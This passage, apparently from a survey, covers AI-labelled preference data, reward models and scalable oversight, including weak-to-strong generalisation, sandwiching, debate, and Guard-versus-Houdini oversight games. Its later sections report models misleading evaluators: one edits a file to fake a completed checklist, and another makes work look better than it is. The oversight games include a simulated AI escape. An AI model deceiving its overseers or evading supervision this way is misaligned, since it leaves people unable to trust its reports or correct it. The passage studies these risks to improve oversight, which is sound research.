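For most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues took labelled pairs, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate AI labels, and restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the AI labels, and one with 30 billion supplied labels in place of human labellers. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates for the DPO version of the method. Opponents and judges differ between rows, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

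| Test | Pooled labels | Corrected labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small and large Qwen labellers | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beat pooling. However, none of the comparison policies was trained on the restored labels alone, so the experiments do not show that the AI labels helped. The disagreement rates of about 40% are well above the 25% at which AI labels stopped helping in the length example. A variant of DIPO that gives human labels extra weight beat plain DIPO in every test, which also suggests that plain DIPO gave the AI labels too much weight.

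Random reversals also imitate a biased judge poorly, because a biased judge's mistakes follow patterns. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, for instance, found that irrelevant cues misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 10% of the time and Qwen3 8B about 22% of the time. The test with two Qwen models is closer to real use, but the same model stood in for people and judged the final answers. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators.

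Removing a judge's known preference without human labels can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on summaries that people had scored. People tended to score longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79), so the correction removed useful information. The judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The developer needs human labels to tell whether the judge's preference is a mistake.

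### Human labels that guide model judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide large models in labelling preference pairs. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, almost all containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million. They then used these to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Annotators checked some pairs using search engines and language models, but made the final decision themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on machine labels, tested it on the human-checked pairs and searched for new pairs similar to those it had judged badly. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong verdict. For each correct verdict with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four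 at p = 0.55 and one at p = 0.9.

A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. These examples need to be chosen carefully. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that using mostly accepted answers as examples raised a judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one test, while using mostly rejected answers had no such effect. That judge accepted or rejected single answers, so the result may not hold for judges that compare two answers.

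The second stage used no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs. To pass their main filter, a pair's existing label had to agree with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, these figures were 71% and 60%.

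Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the final dataset. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so the total was probably under $85,000, although some annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven public tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 75.2%. A Llama policy optimised against the new 8-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9 on four automated tests, compared with 34.4 for one optimised against an older 27-billion-parameter model.

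### What human checking added

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage with only language models and a reward model as filters to isolate the effect of the human labels. The table shows average test scores after eight rounds in an early version of the project.

| Method | Kept pairs only | Kept and reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 | not applicable |
| Filtering by models alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |
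| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points with the kept pairs alone and 8.5 points when the researchers also reversed labels that looked wrong. Reversing labels barely helped without human guidance, probably because the models alone could not reliably identify the wrong labels.

Human labels helped more when annotators had more information and better tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the sets of pairs they labelled. Notes on the task and on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. Labels from people without this help may therefore be little better than machine labels.

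Stronger judges could reduce the need for this work. A combined vote of all the language models used in the project averaged 86.0% on the seven tests, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The project used some of those models only in its final stage, so the comparison in the table may understate what newer judges can do alone. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run fully automatic labelling with the latest reasoning models.

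### Placing the human labels

The first human labels should go to a random audit. A sample of 500 pairs measures an agreement rate of 80% to within about 3.5 points. If the developer keeps the sample out of training, it can be reused to test every later version of the small model. Auditing each kind of prompt separately shows where the labelling procedure needs to change. *HRLAIF* used human checks of 500 pairs in each main category, and found that labelling in several steps improved accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

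A small set of human labels is usually more useful for auditing than for training. In the budget study, training on 230 human pairs halved Qwen's win rate on summaries, but 230 labels are enough to measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about five points. Most of the gains from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, so a developer with $1,000 could reasonably spend $400 on 39,000 synthetic pairs and the rest on about 460 human labels.

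After the audit, human labels help most on pairs where the labellers disagree or the small model is uncertain. *RLTHF* (2025) started with GPT-4o's labels and added human labels to selected pairs over several rounds. Later training worked best with human labels on only 6% to 7% of the data.

Targeted labels are misleading about overall accuracy unless the developer reweights them. Suppose two large models disagree on 1,600 of 10,000 pairs, and people check 400 disagreements and 400 agreements. They reject the main labeller's choice in 200 of the disagreements and 20 of the agreements. The raw error rate is 220 out of 800, or 27.5%. But each checked disagreement represents four pairs and each checked agreement represents 21, so the true rate is about (200 × 4 + 20 × 21)/10,000, or 12.2%.

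A new domain, such as law or medicine, needs its own audit. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends checking a judge against people on every kind of data it will assess. The optimised policy's answers also count as new data, even when the prompts stay the same.

Contested questions need labels from the people who disagree. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 500 labels contains about 25 from its members. If the group is evenly split, the margin of error with 25 labels is about 20 percentage points. Collecting 200 labels from the group reduces it to about seven. The Skywork results offer little guidance on contested questions, because the annotators prioritized pairs with objective answers and discarded those they could not decide.

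Pooling the labels of people with opposite preferences can also lead the small model to pick up superficial features such as formatting, a tendency Liu and colleagues found in early experiments. Recording what each labeller wanted from the answer helped them keep conflicting preferences apart. The developer still has to decide whose preference the small model should follow, and should write that decision into the labelling instructions before any human or model starts labelling.

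## What the method shows about supervising more capable systems

Human audits work only while people can judge the answers. If an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, few people can tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks. Sometimes experts could judge each answer well, but the system produces far more answers than they have time to read.

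In most oversight research, the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Replacing human labellers with a large reward model reverses this. In OpenAI's 2022 gold-model experiment, the large model could score any answer on request, and its scores were correct by definition. People who supervise a system more capable than themselves cannot score every answer on request, and their scores may be wrong.

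One stage of that experiment is closer to the usual problem, because many of the trained small models scored the answers of a policy larger than themselves. The fall in the gold reward therefore shows what can happen when a policy optimises the scores of a weaker supervisor. But these supervisors learned from labels with no mistakes by the experiment's own standard, and human supervisors will not have that benefit.

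### Four experimental designs

Researchers have found several ways to use existing models to study the harder case, in which the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models label training data for larger ones. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach now known as sandwiching. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as placing a model between laypeople and experts in ability. The laypeople try to get good answers from the model, and the experts then check how well they did. Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment, and Kenton and colleagues replaced the laypeople with weak language models.

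| Design | Who supervises | Who learns | What counts as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-model experiment | A large reward model | A small reward model, then a policy | The large model's scores |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (Burns and colleagues) | A small model | A larger pretrained model | Human labels or known answers |
| Sandwiching (Cotra; Bowman and colleagues) | People without expertise, helped by the model | The model in the full proposal; nobody in the 2022 experiment | Answers from experts |
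| Weak judges of strong models (Kenton and colleagues) | A weaker language model | Nobody, as the judge only gives verdicts | Known answers |

The last three designs are more realistic because the supervisor can make mistakes. The experimenter counts those mistakes using better answers that were held back, so these designs are limited to questions that somebody can already answer.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

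Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, began by training a small model on correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

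gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 75% and the student reaches 61.5%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers none of it. The student can improve on its supervisor only by departing from it where it is wrong, whereas a developer training a small reward model tries to remove all copying error.

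Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but how much they improved depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors.

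Two changes helped with reward modelling. Training the student to predict the text of the answers before it saw any preference labels raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment added about five more, bringing the share to between 30% and 40%. However, the researchers found that moment by checking the student against correct labels, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not have.

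A third method worked well on the language tests. It rewarded the student for confidence in its predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The experiments also showed students learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, and errors that were harder to imitate did less damage. This matches the earlier contrast between a large model that errs at random and one that always favours the longer answer.

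Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say, so it could copy human errors more easily than their student models copied the errors of small models. Their student models had also been trained on plenty of human text about tasks like those in the tests. A system with superhuman skills may have learned them in some other way, which may make them harder to draw out with weak labels.

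The experiments used models up to GPT-4, so their percentages are now of mainly historical interest. Later theory has clarified when a student can improve on its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the functions the student can learn include the truth, any average of two such functions is also one it can learn, and training finds the one closest to the supervisor's labels. Then

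student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.10 and the average squared difference between student and supervisor is 0.04, the student's average squared error is at most 0.06. A supervisor can measure this difference without knowing any correct answers. But neural networks generally do not meet the conditions for this bound exactly, and a supervisor who cannot check the answers has no direct way to measure how far the networks are from meeting them.

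For classification, the same paper derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors. These limits imply that the supervisor must already be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the student worse.

### A frontier model in the expert's place

Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching without training a model. People who answered difficult questions by talking to an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. In the full proposal, non-experts use their oversight method to align the model, experts judge the result, and the researchers improve the method and start again. Expert time is expensive, so a capable language model is a tempting replacement for them.

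In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, published in May 2026, Ye and Benton used a large model in place of human labellers. They were interested in tasks where experts can judge answers well but can judge only a small number of them. In one setting, the open model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each text and then scored it.

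The reward model that supervised training was a copy of the same model as the policy. The policy trained against this weaker model, the expert assessed a sample of the new answers, and the researchers used those assessments to improve the reward model before training continued. To improve it, they tried putting the expert's guidance into its prompt, usually as marking criteria, and fine-tuning it on the assessments.

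Training a policy directly on the expert's scores set the ceiling. It took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert assessments it needed.

| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
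| Weak reward model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance added to the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Improving the prompt brought no gain for Haiku, whose reward model was already as good with the original prompt. Haiku may have started closer to its expert because both came from Anthropic and so shared many associations, or because it was more capable than Qwen3-8B. The two settings also used different tasks, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

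The expert's written assessments mattered more than the scores, and were just as useful for fine-tuning with the scores removed. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model to predict only the expert's score, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Some of the difference may come from the type of reward model, since this one output a number without first writing out its reasoning.

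They also looked for a way to predict whether a reward model would be safe to optimise. For a small training step,

change in expert score ≈ step size × average of (proxy advantage × expert score)

An answer's proxy advantage is its score from the weak reward model minus the average score for that prompt. Suppose two answers have advantages of +1 and −1, and the expert scores them 70 and 60. Multiplying each advantage by the expert's score and averaging the results gives +5, so training should help. If the expert's scores are reversed, the average is −5 and training should do harm. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell even when the two sets of judgements were still positively correlated, and estimating the correlation reliably took about 1,000 expert assessments. The correlation was therefore useful for choosing between reward models but poor at warning that training was doing harm.

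Using a frontier model in place of a human expert assumes that the model judges stories and research plans as the expert would, and the study reports no human judgements of the final texts. It also assumes that people could supply assessments of similar length and quality. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 assessments, which would take one person 750 hours at 15 minutes each. The frontier model was also much more capable than the policy throughout, so the study cannot show what happens once a policy surpasses its expert.

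The expert's score may also have been an incomplete measure of quality. When the researchers trained the policy directly on it for longer, the policy's writing became much less varied, and they had to decide by hand when to stop. Two tasks with one or two runs of each method are a small sample, but the finding that detailed criticism makes a reward model harder to exploit is worth testing with human experts.

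### What the gold reward can establish

Experimenters can query the gold model at any point in training, so they can find out how a reward model trained on its labels tends to fail and which remedies help. Those findings are useful whether the labels come from a model or from people.

The method cannot detect the large model's own mistakes, because it treats that model's scores as correct. If the large model gives higher scores to answers that flatter the user and the small model reproduces those scores perfectly, the proxy and gold rewards rise together, just as they could if the large model had no such flaw.

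Evidence that the large reward model can be trusted has to come from outside the method. People can audit answers they are able to judge, and some tasks have outcomes anyone can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But neither kind of evidence necessarily applies to tasks where people cannot judge the answers and no test exists, which are the tasks scalable oversight is meant to address.

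Combining the gold-model and weak-to-strong designs could be useful. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and left open whether a policy could safely optimise them. An experimenter could treat a large model's labels as the truth, train a weak model on a limited number of them, and use the weak model to label data for a stronger reward model. Optimising a policy against the stronger reward model would show whether it keeps its advantage over the weak supervisor. This experiment would still measure success by the large model's standard, but it would include a supervisor that makes mistakes.

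### When people misjudge what a system did

Labeller error is hard to study because labellers usually do not notice their mistakes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) attribute much of this error to people rewarding what they believe a system did rather than what it did. They describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people rewarded it.

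They also cite experiments with language models. In one, a model edited a file so that a simulated supervisor would believe the model had completed a checklist. In another, models misled people who had too little time or knowledge to check the models' answers and programs, making the work look better than it was. Such errors are systematic because training rewards whatever convinces the evaluator, which can make misleading behaviour more common.

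Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength and a value:

actual value = sum of (true strength × value of the feature)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × value of the feature)

In the robot example, grasping the ball has a value of 1. The robot does not grasp the ball, so the true strength of grasping is 0, but the evaluator believes it is 1 and gives feedback of 1 for worthless behaviour. If the developer knew what the evaluator believed, the same feedback would be useful because it would show that the evaluator values grasping. The developer could then reward real grasps rather than the trick.

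This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If people never notice that a program leaks private data, they always treat that feature as absent, so their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind it. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs across all the examples they see cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent those beliefs, but their work is theoretical, with no tests on real labels.

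A reward model trained on the robot videos would probably learn to reward the trick as well. A more capable large model might detect it, perhaps from the fact that the ball never moves with the hand, but auditors who had seen only the video might mark the large model's label as wrong. Settling the disagreement requires better information, such as a second camera angle, rather than more votes from people watching the same video.

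### People who defer to the model

Supervisors can also trust a system too readily. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which participants knew that a chatbot was usually but not always correct. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot's first answer was right on three of the four. Participants answered about 55% correctly on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the chatbot first gave, so their attempts at supervision made the final answers slightly worse than the chatbot's first ones.

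Some participants first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both answers. Reading these did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but those participants trusted the chatbot less and were right more often when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs confirmation.

The second study gave people far more time. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they first read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate. That group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the group without the list. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching, even when those answers were wrong.

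Recchia and colleagues then re-examined the more encouraging data from Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This may be because people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. That strategy is more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone while the person knows things the chatbot does not, but the advantage shrinks as chatbots improve.

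Simulated supervisors may not share these habits, because a language model has no freelance contract, does not get tired after 20 minutes of searching, and may respond differently to confident answers. The evidence so far on how closely model judges match people is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that seeing both sides helped their model judges when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, as it seemed to help people in the first study. But it also made the model judges less accurate when the stronger model was right, and Recchia and colleagues saw no such drop in accuracy in people. The two projects used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an experiment with model judges alone would have suggested a trade-off that people may not face.

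The way researchers measure success can hide deference as well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will be right most of the time, although this amounts to no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth:

score difference = log(belief when the model argues for the truth) − log(belief when it argues for a falsehood)

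If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. A judge who believes both completely gets zero, however accurate the judge looks in ordinary use. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions, with one language model as the judge, debate gave the largest difference. Letting the judge question a single adviser worked worse than giving the judge no help. The measure depends on current models told to imitate truthful and dishonest behaviour, and a system really trying to deceive its judge might behave differently.

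### Chains of AI supervisors

If people cannot supervise a very capable system directly, a series of AI systems might help them do so. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called recursive reward modelling. People first train a system on a task they can judge. That system then helps them judge a harder task, which lets them train a second system on it, and so on.

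One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. People would take far too long to read and rate thousands of whole novels, so other systems help by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and following how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier to judge than the novel, so people can train these systems first. A person still makes the final judgement at every stage, unlike when a large model supplies all the labels.

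The hope is that people can extend trust along a chain of systems, as in a proof by induction. If they can trust the first system, and each trusted system makes the next one trustworthy, they can trust them all. This requires that judging the result of a task is easier than doing the task, and that the systems that help people judge cover every aspect that matters. For example, if nobody checks a novel for plagiarism, training may produce a writer that plagiarises.

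Leike and colleagues name the accumulation of errors as an open question. The total error depends heavily on how much of the earlier error each stage passes on. If each stage adds a new error of 1% and passes on half of the error from the stage before, the total is 1.5% after two stages and never exceeds 2%. If each stage instead enlarges the earlier error by half, the total is 2.5% after two stages and about 13% after five. Ensembles, or systems trained to look for mistakes, might shrink the earlier error at each stage, but the argument by induction fails without some such limit.

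Critics doubt that people would notice if the limit failed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that an AI supervisor with hidden biases may supervise badly, and that a more capable model may exploit that supervisor. The paper also argues that if the finished system appears to misbehave, people may be unable to tell whether it has gone wrong or has understood something they have not. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that, besides accurate feedback, people need tools to look inside the reward model and the trained system for signs of deception.

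In a chain of reward models, checking each model only against the one before it can miss a gradual drift away from human judgement. Suppose the first of five models agrees with people on 95% of pairs of answers, and each later model agrees with the one before it at the same rate. The fifth model could disagree with people on up to 25% of pairs. Where people can still judge the answers, developers should compare every model in the chain with people directly. People cannot make this comparison for harder answers, and models trained on similar data may share mistakes that none of the checks reveal.

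There is little direct evidence on chains of reward models. Burns and colleagues had a small model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for an even larger one. This clearly helped with chess puzzles and helped slightly on language tests, but early experiments found no improvement in reward modelling. Humans did not help at the intermediate stages, so these results are only weak evidence against the method Leike and colleagues proposed.

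Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain would succeed. They had language models play games in which a supervisor, the Guard, tries to stop a usually stronger opponent, the Houdini, from evading it. Each model received one skill rating for each role, and the chance that the Guard wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on the scale used in chess, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. In a chain, each system that a Guard successfully supervises becomes the next Guard. The whole chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its success rate is the product of the individual rates.

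Adding stages narrows the gap at each stage but creates more chances to fail. The table applies the formula to a target 800 points above the first trusted system in general ability, assuming skill in both roles rises in step with general ability.

| Number of stages | Roles equally difficult | Guard 400 points ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
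| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain therefore helps only when supervising is easier than evading supervision. This is close to Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it. Even when supervising is easier, too many stages lower the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues fitted ratings from four games and calculated the best possible chain for a gap of 400 points in general ability. The chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its company. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, which makes the debate figure less impressive. All four rates fell as the gap grew.

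The effect of ability also differed between the games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did almost no better, which is encouraging for oversight. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor. More capable attackers were no better at hiding their flaws, but they more often wrote flaws that worked.

These percentages are rough guides at best. Engels and colleagues prompted models to act as opponents, measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, and tested only single stages. Multiplying the rates assumes the stages are independent. If one shared weakness caused every failure, three stages, each with a 90% success rate, would all succeed 90% of the time instead of 73%. If a Guard can win and still leave the next Guard slightly worse at its job, later stages will fail more often than the formula predicts.

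That last possibility is the most relevant to reward models. A large model with a mild preference for flattery passes it to a small model, which passes it to a policy. Each stage can look like a success, and there is no identifiable moment at which a game is lost. Engels and colleagues say RLHF is one of the settings they would most like to test next. Such a test would need to measure how far each stage has moved from what people want, as well as whether it has clearly failed.
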